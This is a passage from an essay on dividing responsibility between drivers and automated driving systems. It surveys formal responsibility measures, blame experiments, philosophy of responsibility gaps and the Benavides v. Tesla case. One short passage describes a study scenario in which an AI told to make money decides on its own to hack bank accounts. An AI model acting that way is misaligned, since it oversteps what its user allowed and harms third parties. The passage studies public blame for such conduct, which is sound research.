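The operator's share of the information is 79%, because the combined estimate of 8% is much closer to the operator's 1% than to the alarm's 72%. The reasonableness score is 1, the maximum, because ignoring the alarm had by far the better expected payoff given what the operator knew, even though the decision ended badly.

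Reasonableness is closer to fault than a share of causation is, but calculating it requires someone to put a value on each outcome. For a car, that means deciding how bad a needless emergency stop is compared with a missed obstacle. The score is e^U(chosen) / e^U(best), where U is an action's expected payoff, so it also depends on the units. A choice with an expected payoff 0.25 below the best scores 78%, but multiplying every payoff by ten lowers its score to 8%. The score can rank choices, but a value between 0 and 1 has no fixed meaning until people agree on a scale for the payoffs.

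### Who could have made the difference

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from a single event instead of an average. They define an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the fewest other changes needed before the agent's choice becomes decisive. If the choice could never become decisive, the degree is zero. In an election that the winner takes by 11 votes to 0, five of the winner's other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

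Suppose neither the driver nor the system brakes, and the car hits an obstacle it would have avoided if either had braked. The driver's braking would have prevented the crash with no other change, so k is 0 and the driver's degree is 1. The system's degree is also 1, for the same reason.

In another crash, the system handed over late and the driver did not brake. Preventing the crash required both a timely handover and braking. Braking would have made a difference only if the handover had also been timely, so k is 1 and the driver's degree is 1/2. The late handover also has a degree of 1/2.

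The degrees add up to 2 in the first crash, 1 in the second, and 6 in the 6–5 election. They are not parts of a whole, so a jury could not use them as percentages of fault. Chockler and Halpern mention work on an alternative based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the difference each party makes over every order in which the parties could act. Shapley values add up to 1 here, but each party gets 1/2 in both crashes, so the values don't show whether either party could have prevented the crash alone.

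The answer for the late handover also depends on how the analyst describes the driver. If the analyst treats the failure to brake as the driver's choice, the driver's degree is 1/2, even if the handover came too late for anyone to brake. The analyst could instead ask whether the driver would have braked given enough time. If so, a timely handover alone would have prevented the crash, so the late handover's degree is 1 and the driver's is 0.

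In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) accepts that two closely related models can give different answers, and sees this as an advantage because it makes people argue about which model describes the world better. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but in a dispute over whether the driver had time to brake, the parties have to settle that fact before the formula is useful.

Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the *degree of blame*. This is the degree of responsibility the agent could have expected to bear, given its beliefs beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if each marksman believes that all ten rifles are equally likely to hold the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of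 1/10.

A driver who stops watching the road might believe there is a 5% chance that the car will fail to brake for a stopped vehicle ahead. If the driver's own braking would have prevented the crash, the degree of blame is 0.05. A driver who knew that the system ignored stopped vehicles at high speed might put the chance at 90%, which gives 0.9. The calculation can also use what the driver should have known, but deciding that is a legal or moral question. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) also makes each party's blameworthiness depend on what that party knew.

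### Taking away someone's options

A late handover can leave a driver free to act but with few useful actions. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, measure how much robots and people moving through the same space limit each other's actions. They compare the number of moves open to a person given what a robot actually did with the number if the robot had behaved as expected. For example, if a pedestrian would have had ten possible moves had the robot stayed still as expected, but has only six because it moved, the reduction is (10 − 6) / 10, or 0.4.

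The calculation can miss an influence when two parties block the same moves. In a simulated crossing with one robot and seven pedestrians, the robot and one pedestrian each blocked the same two moves of another pedestrian. If either had stayed still, the other would have blocked both moves anyway, so each scored zero on its own. The researchers therefore also calculate scores for groups. The individual scores showed the robot restricting three of the seven pedestrians, while the group scores showed it helping to restrict all seven.

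They did not test the measure on handovers, but the same idea applies. With six seconds' warning, a driver might be able to stop, move left or move right. With two seconds, the driver might only be able to swerve left. The late warning has removed two of the three options, a reduction of 0.67.

That figure depends on treating six seconds as the expected warning. In the simulations, the expected behaviour was to stand still, which would make no sense for a car on an expressway. For a handover, somebody has to decide how much warning the car should give, which is already a judgment about the manufacturer's duty.

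### When the parties act in turn

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses an all-or-nothing test. Someone is *counterfactually responsible* for a bad outcome if they could have taken an action that guaranteed avoiding it, whatever the others did. If nobody could have, there is a *responsibility gap*. This is a narrower idea than the gap that philosophers debate. If several parties could have, there is *diffusion* of responsibility, and each can blame the others. The test gives very different results for the two crashes above.

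| What would have prevented the crash | Degree of responsibility | Who could have guaranteed prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Braking by either the driver or the system | 1 each | Both (diffusion) |
| A timely handover and braking by the driver | 1/2 each | Neither (gap) |

A responsibility gap sometimes disappears when the parties act in turn, each knowing what the others have already done. In one example, Ann, Bob and Charles will be disqualified from a dance competition unless a man and a woman wear the same colour. If they choose separately, nobody can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified.

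Knowing who decided first doesn't always show who is responsible. In many American states, a condemned prisoner is spared only if a clemency board and then the governor agree. If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it. But the board could not have guaranteed clemency either, because the governor might have refused, so nobody is counterfactually responsible for the execution, even if the prisoner was innocent.

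A late handover leaves the same gap in responsibility. The driver can no longer prevent the crash, and a timely handover would not have guaranteed safety, because the driver might not have braked. The gap disappears if the car can reliably stop by itself, because the system can then guarantee safety. Jiang and Naumov suggest that responsibility for a machine's actions should, for now, probably pass to its owners and manufacturers. A dependable automatic stop, or minimal risk manoeuvre, would therefore make it clearer who should answer for a crash, as well as preventing some crashes.

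Their test can also give an odd answer when the analysis starts too late. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry that was too heavy to stop in time hit his car from behind. In their model the uncle alone is responsible, because only he could have made sure there was no collision, by driving on. The model leaves out the lorry driver's earlier choice of how closely to follow. If an analysis of the Xiaomi crash began at the warning, it would also leave out the previous seventeen minutes.

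Jiang and Naumov proved that checking a large system for these problems is difficult. Thirty yes-or-no choices produce more than a billion combinations, and no method can be fast for every large system if widely held assumptions in computer science are right. Surprisingly, checking that a system has neither gaps nor diffusion is easier than checking for gaps alone. A handover between one driver and one car involves few enough choices for a designer to check by hand.

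### From contribution to fault

These measures are most useful for showing when a person has a duty but no influence over the outcome. Douer and Meyer describe a weapon operator who sits in an isolated room and presses a button whenever a light comes on. The operator formally authorises every shot, but the operator's actions can be predicted entirely from the light, so the operator's share is zero. A manufacturer could make the same calculation for a driver in the last two seconds before a collision. If even an ideal driver's share were close to zero, a manual that made the driver fully responsible for those seconds would require something the design did not allow.

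The manufacturer would have to calculate the driver's share for emergencies separately. A driver might have control in 10% of all situations but in none of the dangerous ones, and an overall average would not show this.

Douer and Meyer reject the 1/(k + 1) formula for design work because it requires a known set of actions and a known outcome, while a designer has to consider many possible futures. An investigator has one crash to explain and, ideally, a good record of it. The degree of responsibility suits that task and the average suits design, so the two approaches conflict less than this criticism implies.

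Neither approach can settle who was at fault. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken, though they consider both necessary for moral questions. They also suggest "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. Douer and Meyer describe how much people contribute without recommending how much people should contribute, but they hope courts and regulators will use the results.

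The San Antonio crash shows that these numbers are not enough to determine fault. The driver's average share may have been small whenever BlueCruise was on. But an attentive driver would very probably have braked in time to avoid the stopped Honda, and the car would also have prevented the crash if it had braked in time. The driver and the car therefore each have a degree of responsibility of 1, and so would a driver who had suffered a sudden stroke at the wheel. To decide who was at fault, a court would need to know why the driver was not watching, what Ford had told him about the system's limits, and what Ford knew about how people used it.

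## Whom people blame, and whether the blame is fair

When jurors and newspaper readers hear that a person and a machine were both driving and that somebody died, they decide who is to blame without calculating how much each contributed. Psychologists study these judgments by describing imaginary crashes and asking people who was at fault. Their experiments help predict how juries and the public will react to a real crash, but whether the blame is fair is a separate, moral question.

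### When both drivers make a mistake

Awad, Levine and six co-authors (2020) ran five studies with 4,913 people in the United States. They described a car with a primary driver, who drives, and a secondary driver, who monitors the first and steps in to correct errors. Either could be a person or a machine. Having a person monitor a machine resembles Tesla's Autopilot, and the reverse resembles Toyota's Guardian, which can override the driver in an emergency.

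In the basic version, a pedestrian died in one of two kinds of crash. In a *missed intervention*, the primary driver stays on a course that will hit the pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing, so both make a mistake. In a *bad intervention*, the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. For the machine, some participants rated the car and others its manufacturer.

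Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the paper, gave the average ratings from the second study:

| Who drives | Missed: person | Missed: machine | Bad: person | Bad: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 75.7 | 36.3 | 84.5 | 17.6 |
| Person, with a machine monitoring | 72.8 | 48.5 | 24.0 | 78.2 |
| Machine, with a person monitoring | 70.2 | 59.5 | 83.1 | 22.1 |
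| Machine alone | 32.6 | 75.6 | 29.6 | 80.6 |

Participants blamed the machine much less when it shared control with a person, but blamed the person only slightly less. They rated the blame at 75.6 for a machine that drove alone and failed to swerve, 59.5 when a person was monitoring it, and 48.5 when it was monitoring a person. For the person, the rating was 75.7 when the person drove alone and 70.2 or 72.8 when the person shared control with a machine.

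The researchers don't know why. Participants rated people and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of machines probably aren't the reason. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press statement about the study, suggests that the public does not yet see an AI-controlled car as an agent that decides freely.

Bad interventions were an exception, because participants blamed whichever driver had swerved. When the machine overrode a person and hit the pedestrian, participants gave it 78.2 points of blame and the person 24.0. If Tesla's new collision-avoidance software takes control from a driver and swerves into someone, the public will probably blame Tesla.

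The size of the main effect varied greatly between studies. After a missed intervention, participants rated the person about 17 points higher than the machine in the first two studies. The gap was 11 points in the fourth study, which presented the crash as a news article, and 2.6 points in the fifth, which used similar articles with 2,000 people selected to represent the American population. In the third study, the drivers had to hit either one pedestrian or five. The 2018 version reported no reliable difference between people and machines in that study, but the published analysis, which dropped ratings of the car's programmer, found a gap of 3.6 points.

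Awad and Levine expect juries to be too lenient with carmakers when both drivers err, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed. They point out that before the 1960s American carmakers escaped most liability for injured occupants because people blamed drivers for crashes, and that carmakers improved their designs only after new laws forced them to. This history is a good argument for regulation, but the experiments are a weaker one because 2.6 points out of 100 is a small bias and a real jury hears far more evidence than a short article contains.

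### Blaming a driver who was less able to respond

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people make allowances for a driver whose ability to respond has declined. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and gave each one of five stories. In every story, a car that has driven itself well for a long time meets a situation it does not recognise and tells the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to do so and the car crashes. One driver had been watching the road throughout. Two had chosen a distraction, one looking for a podcast and the other reading the news. Of the remaining two, one was thinking about dinner and the other was daydreaming about a holiday.

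On a 100-point scale, the participants rated the distracted drivers' awareness of the situation about 31 points lower than the attentive driver's, and they thought the distracted drivers less able to take control. But these ratings of ability had no detectable effect on how much responsibility they gave the driver. They held the driver more responsible than the manufacturer by an estimated 56 points, and more responsible than the car by an estimated 65. They also treated a wandering mind much like a deliberate distraction, and did not shift blame to the manufacturer in either case.

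Beckers and colleagues use the term *culpability gap* for cases in which the driver receives more blame than their ability to change the outcome justifies. This breaks the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability. Many participants defended their ratings by writing that the driver had chosen to use the system, should have expected it to fail or should have known what the manual required. The few who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, gave the driver less responsibility.

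The participants' judgment is easier to defend than the paper suggests. The stories did not specify how many seconds the driver had or that the crash was unavoidable. In four of the five, inattention made the driver less able to respond, and a Level 2 driver has a duty to pay attention. Participants may have been blaming the inattention itself. This defence is weaker when the driver was daydreaming, since nobody decides to let their mind wander, and long periods of supervision make it more likely. Also, 201 of the 250 participants rarely or never drove a partially automated car, so most had little experience of the problem.

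### Where the results conflict

Other studies have found that people do consider how much control the person had. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023), in *Human and machine drivers*, asked 1,657 people in China and South Korea about imaginary crashes modelled on a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The person in the car was a supervisor, a backup driver or just a passenger. The more the car did by itself, the less responsibility participants assigned to the person, partly because they thought the person had less control. When the driver and a conditionally automated car had jointly caused the crash, participants wanted the driver and the manufacturer to share responsibility.

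This is compatible with Beckers and colleagues' results if people excuse a loss of control that comes with someone's role but not one that comes from inattention. Zhai and colleagues changed the person's role, while Beckers and colleagues kept the role the same and changed what the driver was doing. An experiment that varied both could test this explanation.

*Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions* (Mei, Cannon and colleagues, 2025) compared driving with air traffic control. The main sample was 988 people selected to represent the British population, and a separate group of 301 gave similar results. The AI was either a tool that analysed information for a person, a trainee that acted under a person's supervision, or a manager that controlled everything. In both settings, participants blamed the AI more than the person when the AI was a tool or a manager, and blamed the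 person more when the AI was a trainee.

The researchers call the trainee arrangement Level 3, but it is closer to Level 2 on the SAE scale because the human supervises the AI and keeps the right of control. The finding therefore agrees with the earlier experiments on drivers who supervise the car, but it is poor evidence about true Level 3 drivers, who are allowed to read until the car signals them to take over.

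Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, cite Mei and colleagues as showing that people blame humans less than automated vehicles, but they omit the trainee result. In Carro and Lagnado's own experiments, which are not about driving, blame depended strongly on who made the harmful choice. In one story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system decides by itself to hack bank accounts. Participants gave the AI 73.7 points of blame out of 100 and the user 49.7. When the user had ordered the hacking, the AI received 47.4 and the user 86.7.

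In another version, Carro and Lagnado added the system's developer to the story. Participants then rated the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause. Journalists and lawyers might therefore change how people see a driver by mentioning who designed the car. However, Beckers and colleagues asked about the manufacturer, and their participants still blamed the driver most.

*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, about self-driving ambulances. The staff were told that the crew would not have to operate the steering wheel or pedals, but 21 of the 34 still said the crew would be most responsible for a crash on an ordinary trip. Eight chose the driving system or its maker, and five chose the fire department. For an emergency trip, 19 chose the crew. The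 18 people who chose the crew both times gave it about 85% of the responsibility on average.

These answers go against the trend Zhai and colleagues found, that people assign less responsibility to those with less control. The staff may have been thinking of their professional duties towards patients and the public, and the survey left unclear whether the crew would have to monitor the driving. One respondent would refuse to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash while it was on. The survey shows that some people accept blame for a machine they would not be driving, but it covered only one fire station and cannot show what other emergency workers think.

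People also disagree about the same crash. In *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes*, Zhai, Gao and colleagues (2023) analysed public comments on the Uber crash and then ran an experiment. People held both the test driver and the manufacturer responsible, the driver more so, and gave opposing reasons for their views.

Together, the driving studies suggest that people look first for someone whose job was to watch. They blame that person heavily even if the job was hard to do well. This judgment about role responsibility helps explain why the supervisor of a machine can receive more blame than the machine that made the first mistake.

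### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. She compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The operator bears the moral and legal consequences of an accident, which protects the technology and its reputation. Elish allows that this can happen unintentionally as well as by design.

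Her 2019 paper, *Moral Crumple Zones*, draws on well-known accidents and their press coverage. One is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the system sent a command to close the valve, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed. They then reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. She also discusses Air France Flight 447, after which much of the coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes despite the sudden handover.

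These cases show that the pattern exists, but a few famous accidents cannot show how common it is. Elish chose them to illustrate the idea, so she had no reason to include accidents after which everyone blamed the manufacturer. Both also involved trained professionals working for a company, whereas a motorist usually chooses to buy the system and switch it on. Since she wrote, the Paris appeal court has convicted Airbus and Air France, in 2026, seventeen years after the crash, so the pilots did not take all the blame in the end.

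The experiments offer some support from outside aviation and nuclear power, since participants blamed machines less when a person shared control. But neither the experiments nor the accidents can show that a particular operator was a moral crumple zone. The term implies that the blame was undeserved, so applying it fairly requires a reason to think the operator was not at fault. A driver who ignored the road for a minute may deserve much of the blame.

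### Does blame require control and knowledge?

Many philosophers hold that we can blame people for an outcome only if they had control over it and knew what they were doing. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who excused acts done under compulsion or in ignorance. It gives the following argument about a late handover:

1. People are blameworthy for an outcome only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, enough to use that control.
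2. A driver who receives control too late has neither the control nor the knowledge needed to prevent the crash.
3. The driver is therefore not blameworthy for failing to prevent the crash at that moment.

The public does not seem to accept the first premise. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) ran seven experiments with 2,668 people, comparing the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of the three could control the vehicle, which injured a pedestrian in the same way each time. Participants held the occupants of the driverless vehicles more responsible. They did not think those occupants had more control, but they expected them to foresee what might happen.

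That is evidence about how people judge, and people can judge unfairly. The participants may also have had a different sense of responsibility in mind. Someone can reasonably expect the owner of a driverless car to help compensate a victim, because the owner chose to put the car on the road, and still think the owner did nothing wrong.

A harder objection concerns choices that make no difference. Suppose a driver receives control half a second before hitting a pedestrian and decides not to brake because he wants to hit them. He could not have prevented the collision, but he is clearly blameworthy for something. The first premise still holds if we blame him for his choice and not for the collision. The Xiaomi driver, who braked and steered within about a second of the warning, made no such choice.

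The second premise depends on what counts as too late, because control is a matter of degree. A driver with two seconds may be unable to avoid a crash but able to make it less severe by braking. A person can also have time to act but not know what is happening. The crew of Flight 447 had more than four minutes, but misleading warnings made it hard to tell what the aircraft was doing. The time between the handover and the impact is therefore not enough to decide whether a person had a fair chance.

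The premise is false for some of the best-known crashes. In San Antonio, BlueCruise never handed control back, and the driver had time to look up, see the stopped Honda and brake. In Katy, the driver pressed the accelerator himself, so nobody forced control on him unless he had lost consciousness, as he says he had. The argument works best for cases like the last few seconds of the Xiaomi crash.

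### Tracing fault to an earlier choice

Even a sound argument about the last few seconds excuses the driver only for those seconds. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we still blame them because they chose to drink and then drive. Philosophers call this *tracing*: a person who lacks control can be at fault because of a choice they made earlier, when they had control. The Philadelphia driver is a clear example, because her drinking and speeding came before the few seconds in which she could have responded.

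Tracing fault to an earlier choice works only if the person could have foreseen the danger when making that choice. The philosopher Manuel Vargas argued in 2005 that this condition often fails, since people rarely foresee where an ordinary choice will lead. In automated driving, the two obvious choices to trace fault to are switching the system on and looking away from the road.

Switching the system on is usually a weak reason to blame the driver. The law allows it, the manufacturer encourages it, and nearly every trip ends safely. A driver may know that all software sometimes fails, but that is like knowing that all tyres sometimes burst. The case for blame is stronger if the driver knows of a specific danger. The Mountain View driver knew that his car made errors at the place where he crashed, so he had good reason to steer there himself.

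Looking away is a better reason to blame the driver at Level 2, where the driver's main task is to watch, and better still if the driver has just ignored an alert. But as Bainbridge argued, the task itself causes some of the inattention. A driver whose thoughts drift after forty quiet minutes has not chosen to stop paying attention, unlike one who picks up a phone. Participants in the experiment by Beckers and colleagues treated the two alike, which seems unfair to the driver whose thoughts drifted.

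At Level 3, blame for a crash usually cannot be traced to an earlier choice by the driver, such as reading a book, because the driver is allowed to look away while the system is on. It could still be traced to something the rules forbid, such as leaving the seat. Lawmakers who allow drivers to stop watching therefore give up the most natural reason for blaming them when a takeover goes wrong.

Anyone who traces a driver's fault back to an earlier decision should do the same for the manufacturer. Its engineers had test data and no emergency to deal with when they set the warning times and attention checks, so they had far more knowledge and control than the driver had in the last few seconds. If they could have foreseen that many drivers would stop watching, there is at least as much reason to look for fault in their choice as in the driver's decision to press a button.

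### Is there a responsibility gap?

If the driver had no fair chance and a machine cannot be at fault, it might seem that nobody is to blame. Andreas Matthias described this problem in a 2004 paper, *The Responsibility Gap*. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can control it and predict what it will do. But a machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour, so eventually neither can predict or control it well enough. In Matthias's view, it would then be unjust to blame them, and no one else would be left to blame.

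*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) connects the problem to cars in which the driver gives the vehicle part of the control. It adds that at some moments no human is clearly in control of a vehicle that can kill people, and treats this as perhaps more worrying than the gap itself.

Matthias's argument doesn't fit most of the arbiters in the crashes described so far. Ford's engineers chose the speed above which cruise control ignored stationary vehicles, and they knew exactly what the rule would do. A neural network that steers from camera images is less predictable, but manufacturers generally train such software before releasing it, so they can test the finished version and foresee what kinds of errors it will make and roughly how often.

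Some philosophers conclude that a responsibility gap does not have to exist. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether one appears depends on how people choose to assign responsibility, and that complex technology does not make one inevitable. If we require it, designers and firms can explain what went wrong, repair the fault and compensate the victims. Courts can also fine a company, as the Paris court fined Airbus.

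This reply covers most of what victims and regulators need. It is less convincing about moral blame, because in a large firm each engineer may have made a reasonable decision with limited information, and the dangerous combination may have been nobody's idea. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci made a useful distinction in 2021 between four gaps:

- in culpability, when nobody deserves blame
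- in moral accountability, when nobody can explain their part in what happened
- in public accountability, when no official or organisation has to answer to the public
- in active responsibility, when nobody sees it as their job to prevent the harm

A firm that keeps good records, answers to a regulator and puts someone in charge of safe handovers can close the last three. The first may remain open, and sometimes it should, because some harms are nobody's fault. It would be unfair to close it by blaming whoever happened to be in the driver's seat.

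### Meaningful human control

In 2018, Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to prevent such gaps. They took the phrase *meaningful human control* from debates about autonomous weapons and gave it two conditions. The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. This is close to the philosophers' idea of tracing, but designers must meet it before anything goes wrong. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) sums up the two conditions as matching the system to human reasons and human capabilities.

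A car that drives itself could satisfy both conditions, and having an alert driver does not guarantee that a car satisfies either. A car can also obey its driver and still fail the tracking condition. The Tesla in Katy responded to the driver's foot on the accelerator, but not to the reasons for a 30 mph limit on a street of houses. The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons matter most when a driver, a regulator and people outside the car want different things, so designers have to decide.

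BlueCruise, as it worked in the San Antonio crash, did badly on both the tracking and tracing conditions. The system ignored stopped vehicles at high speed to avoid false alarms, so it tracked one human reason instead of a more important one. Responsibility was also hard to trace to the driver, because the manual did not mention the cut-off. Ford's engineers knew about the cut-off, but it is less clear whether any one of them also knew how little drivers would watch the road. To meet the tracing condition, Ford would have had to make sure that somebody knew both.

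Later researchers turned the two conditions into four properties that a designer can check. George and colleagues summarise them:

- The system has a clearly defined domain of use, set by moral as well as technical limits, and stays within it.
- The people and the system have compatible pictures of each other and of the situation.
- The people have enough ability and authority to control the outcome.
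- Someone who is aware of their responsibility stands behind each of the system's actions.

The third property restates the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability. The fourth goes further, because it is not met when a driver can act but doesn't realise that the job is theirs. The four properties are mainly useful before a crash, when a manufacturer can still change the design, and none of them provides a way to divide blame afterwards.

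### How responsible drivers feel

The fourth property raises the question of whether drivers who share control with a machine feel responsible for what it does. George and colleagues studied this in their 2026 experiment in the Delft simulator. Each of the 24 drivers made four trips with haptic shared control and four with traded control. On every trip the automation silently failed and steered towards a motorcyclist, so the driver had to intervene. After each trip, drivers rated from 1 to 10 how much control they had felt and how responsible they had felt.

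The researchers expected drivers to feel more responsible if they had intervened more often or had moved the car further from the automation's planned path. The data supported neither prediction. They also expected drivers who reacted faster to feel more in control, but drivers who reacted more slowly tended to feel more in control. One possible explanation is that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which a driver notices more. If so, feeling in control is a poor guide to how well someone is supervising the automation.

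With haptic shared control, drivers reacted sooner to the failure and kept a larger safety margin from the motorcyclist than they did with traded control, which supports Abbink's side of the debate with De Winter. These results come from simple versions of both designs, without the warnings a production car would give.

The drivers' written answers give some idea of what made them feel more or less responsible. Some felt more responsible in dangerous situations such as overtaking, or because they did not trust the system. Others felt less responsible on a monotonous stretch of road, or when their hands were off the wheel under traded control. One felt less responsible under haptic shared control when the motor seemed to force the car into a move. Another knew they were responsible even when not actively controlling the car.

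These comments come from a small group, all of whom knew that the automation might fail. They suggest that ordinary drivers may feel least responsible when using a reliable Level 2 system on a quiet motorway, even though the law and the public still hold them responsible. Designers could strengthen drivers' sense of responsibility by making them intervene more often, but George and colleagues warn that this may conflict with making the car safe.

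## How courts divide fault between driver and manufacturer

After a crash, a court may have to decide who pays, how much, and whether anybody goes to prison. Judges and juries use legal rules much older than driver assistance, and in civil cases they often have to assign each party a percentage of the fault.

In an early New Jersey case, Milton Packin appealed against a speeding ticket in 1969, arguing that his cruise control was at fault. According to Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes*, the judge replied that a motorist who entrusts a car to an automatic device is still driving it and is not "less responsible for its operation". This seemed fair because Packin had switched the device on and chosen the speed. But a speeding ticket concerns only the driver and the state, so the case did not settle what a manufacturer might owe a victim.

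### What a victim can claim

American rules differ between states. Those described here are mainly Florida's, which governed the case of Benavides v. Tesla.

*Negligence* is causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who looks away from the road can be negligent, and so can a manufacturer that never tests whether people can respond to its takeover requests.

A manufacturer can be liable for a product defect even if it was careful. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. It is also defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A plaintiff could use either test against a car that hands over control too late. Inadequate warnings can also make a product defective, and a plaintiff could use this argument in cases of mode confusion,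 where the driver misunderstands which mode the car is in.

Under *comparative fault*, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame, and in Florida each defendant generally pays only its own percentage of the damages. Since 2023, most plaintiffs in Florida negligence cases, including injured drivers who sue, recover nothing if they are more than half to blame for their own harm.

*Punitive damages* are an extra sum meant to punish the defendant and discourage similar conduct. Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. For a carmaker, the standard is "a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter".

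Each of these claims requires that the defendant's conduct was a substantial cause of the injury, though not necessarily the only or main cause. A manufacturer therefore cannot escape liability just by showing that the driver had control at the moment of impact.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts of Benavides v. Tesla. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, with Autopilot steering along Card Sound Road, an undivided two-lane road with few lights. Autopilot limited its cruising speed there to 45 mph, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and the car was travelling at 62 mph.

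The driver dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two pedestrians, Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo suffered serious injuries.

McGee and the software were each controlling part of the car. His foot overrode the cruise control, but the automatic steering stayed on. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display showed a message that the cruise control would not brake. The car later detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not warn him about them or brake. Autopilot aborted 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 62 mph about 46 metres from the Tahoe. It gave a visual alert, and no cause for the abort was recorded.

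The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled automatic emergency braking. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or whether they had failed on their own. Nobody had shown which part of the software that switches control kept the brakes off.

McGee admitted to the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. If he had been watching, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed. He knew that driving safely was his job and that the car would not stop for signs. But he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, including with parked cars.

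### The case against Tesla

The plaintiffs were Angulo and Benavides Leon's family. They argued that Autopilot's design was defective because it worked on roads it was not meant for, checked drivers' attention poorly, and neither braked for obstacles it had detected nor warned McGee about them. According to Tesla's manual, automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software allowed it on Card Sound Road. General Motors already restricted Super Cruise to suitable roads, so Tesla could have done the same. The NTSB had recommended such a restriction in 2017.

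The evidence about attention was more damaging. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and switched Autopilot on again. On his last trip, he had already had one lockout and five audible warnings, and one more chime would have locked him out again. Alan Moore, another expert for the plaintiffs, suggested disabling automatic steering for a week after three lockouts, which Tesla could have done without better sensors.

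Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn McGee because everyone knows that driving without paying attention is dangerous. Judge Beth Bloom thought the question was instead whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious. She noted that the name "Autopilot" could mislead people and that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had called cars using it safer than human drivers.

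In June 2025 Bloom let the claims about design and warnings go to a jury. She rejected a claim of negligent misrepresentation because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said, even if McGee had. She also rejected a claim that the car had a manufacturing defect.

### Tesla's defence and the missing data

In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. It said he was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, and that no other car would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go'". Under Florida law, juries must judge a design by the technology available when the manufacturer made the product, and Tesla argued that no 2019 car could have prevented this crash. Its expert had tested cars from Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo. Bloom excluded his daytime tests at 25 mph as too different from the crash but allowed his night tests at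 about 60 mph.

Tesla also disputed that the alleged defects caused the crash. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and that other drivers ran the same stop sign without it. Disabling Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from speeding. Tesla also warned that making companies pay when a safety feature emboldens a few reckless drivers would discourage companies from offering such features.

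Tesla's argument about causation is stronger than its argument about design. A lockout that a driver can cancel by briefly parking is hard to defend, especially after 23 lockouts. But nobody can know whether a longer suspension would have kept McGee's eyes on the road that night. The plaintiffs only had to prove that it more likely than not would have. The jury could reasonably accept this, because a driver who has to steer for himself has a strong reason not to search the floor for a phone.

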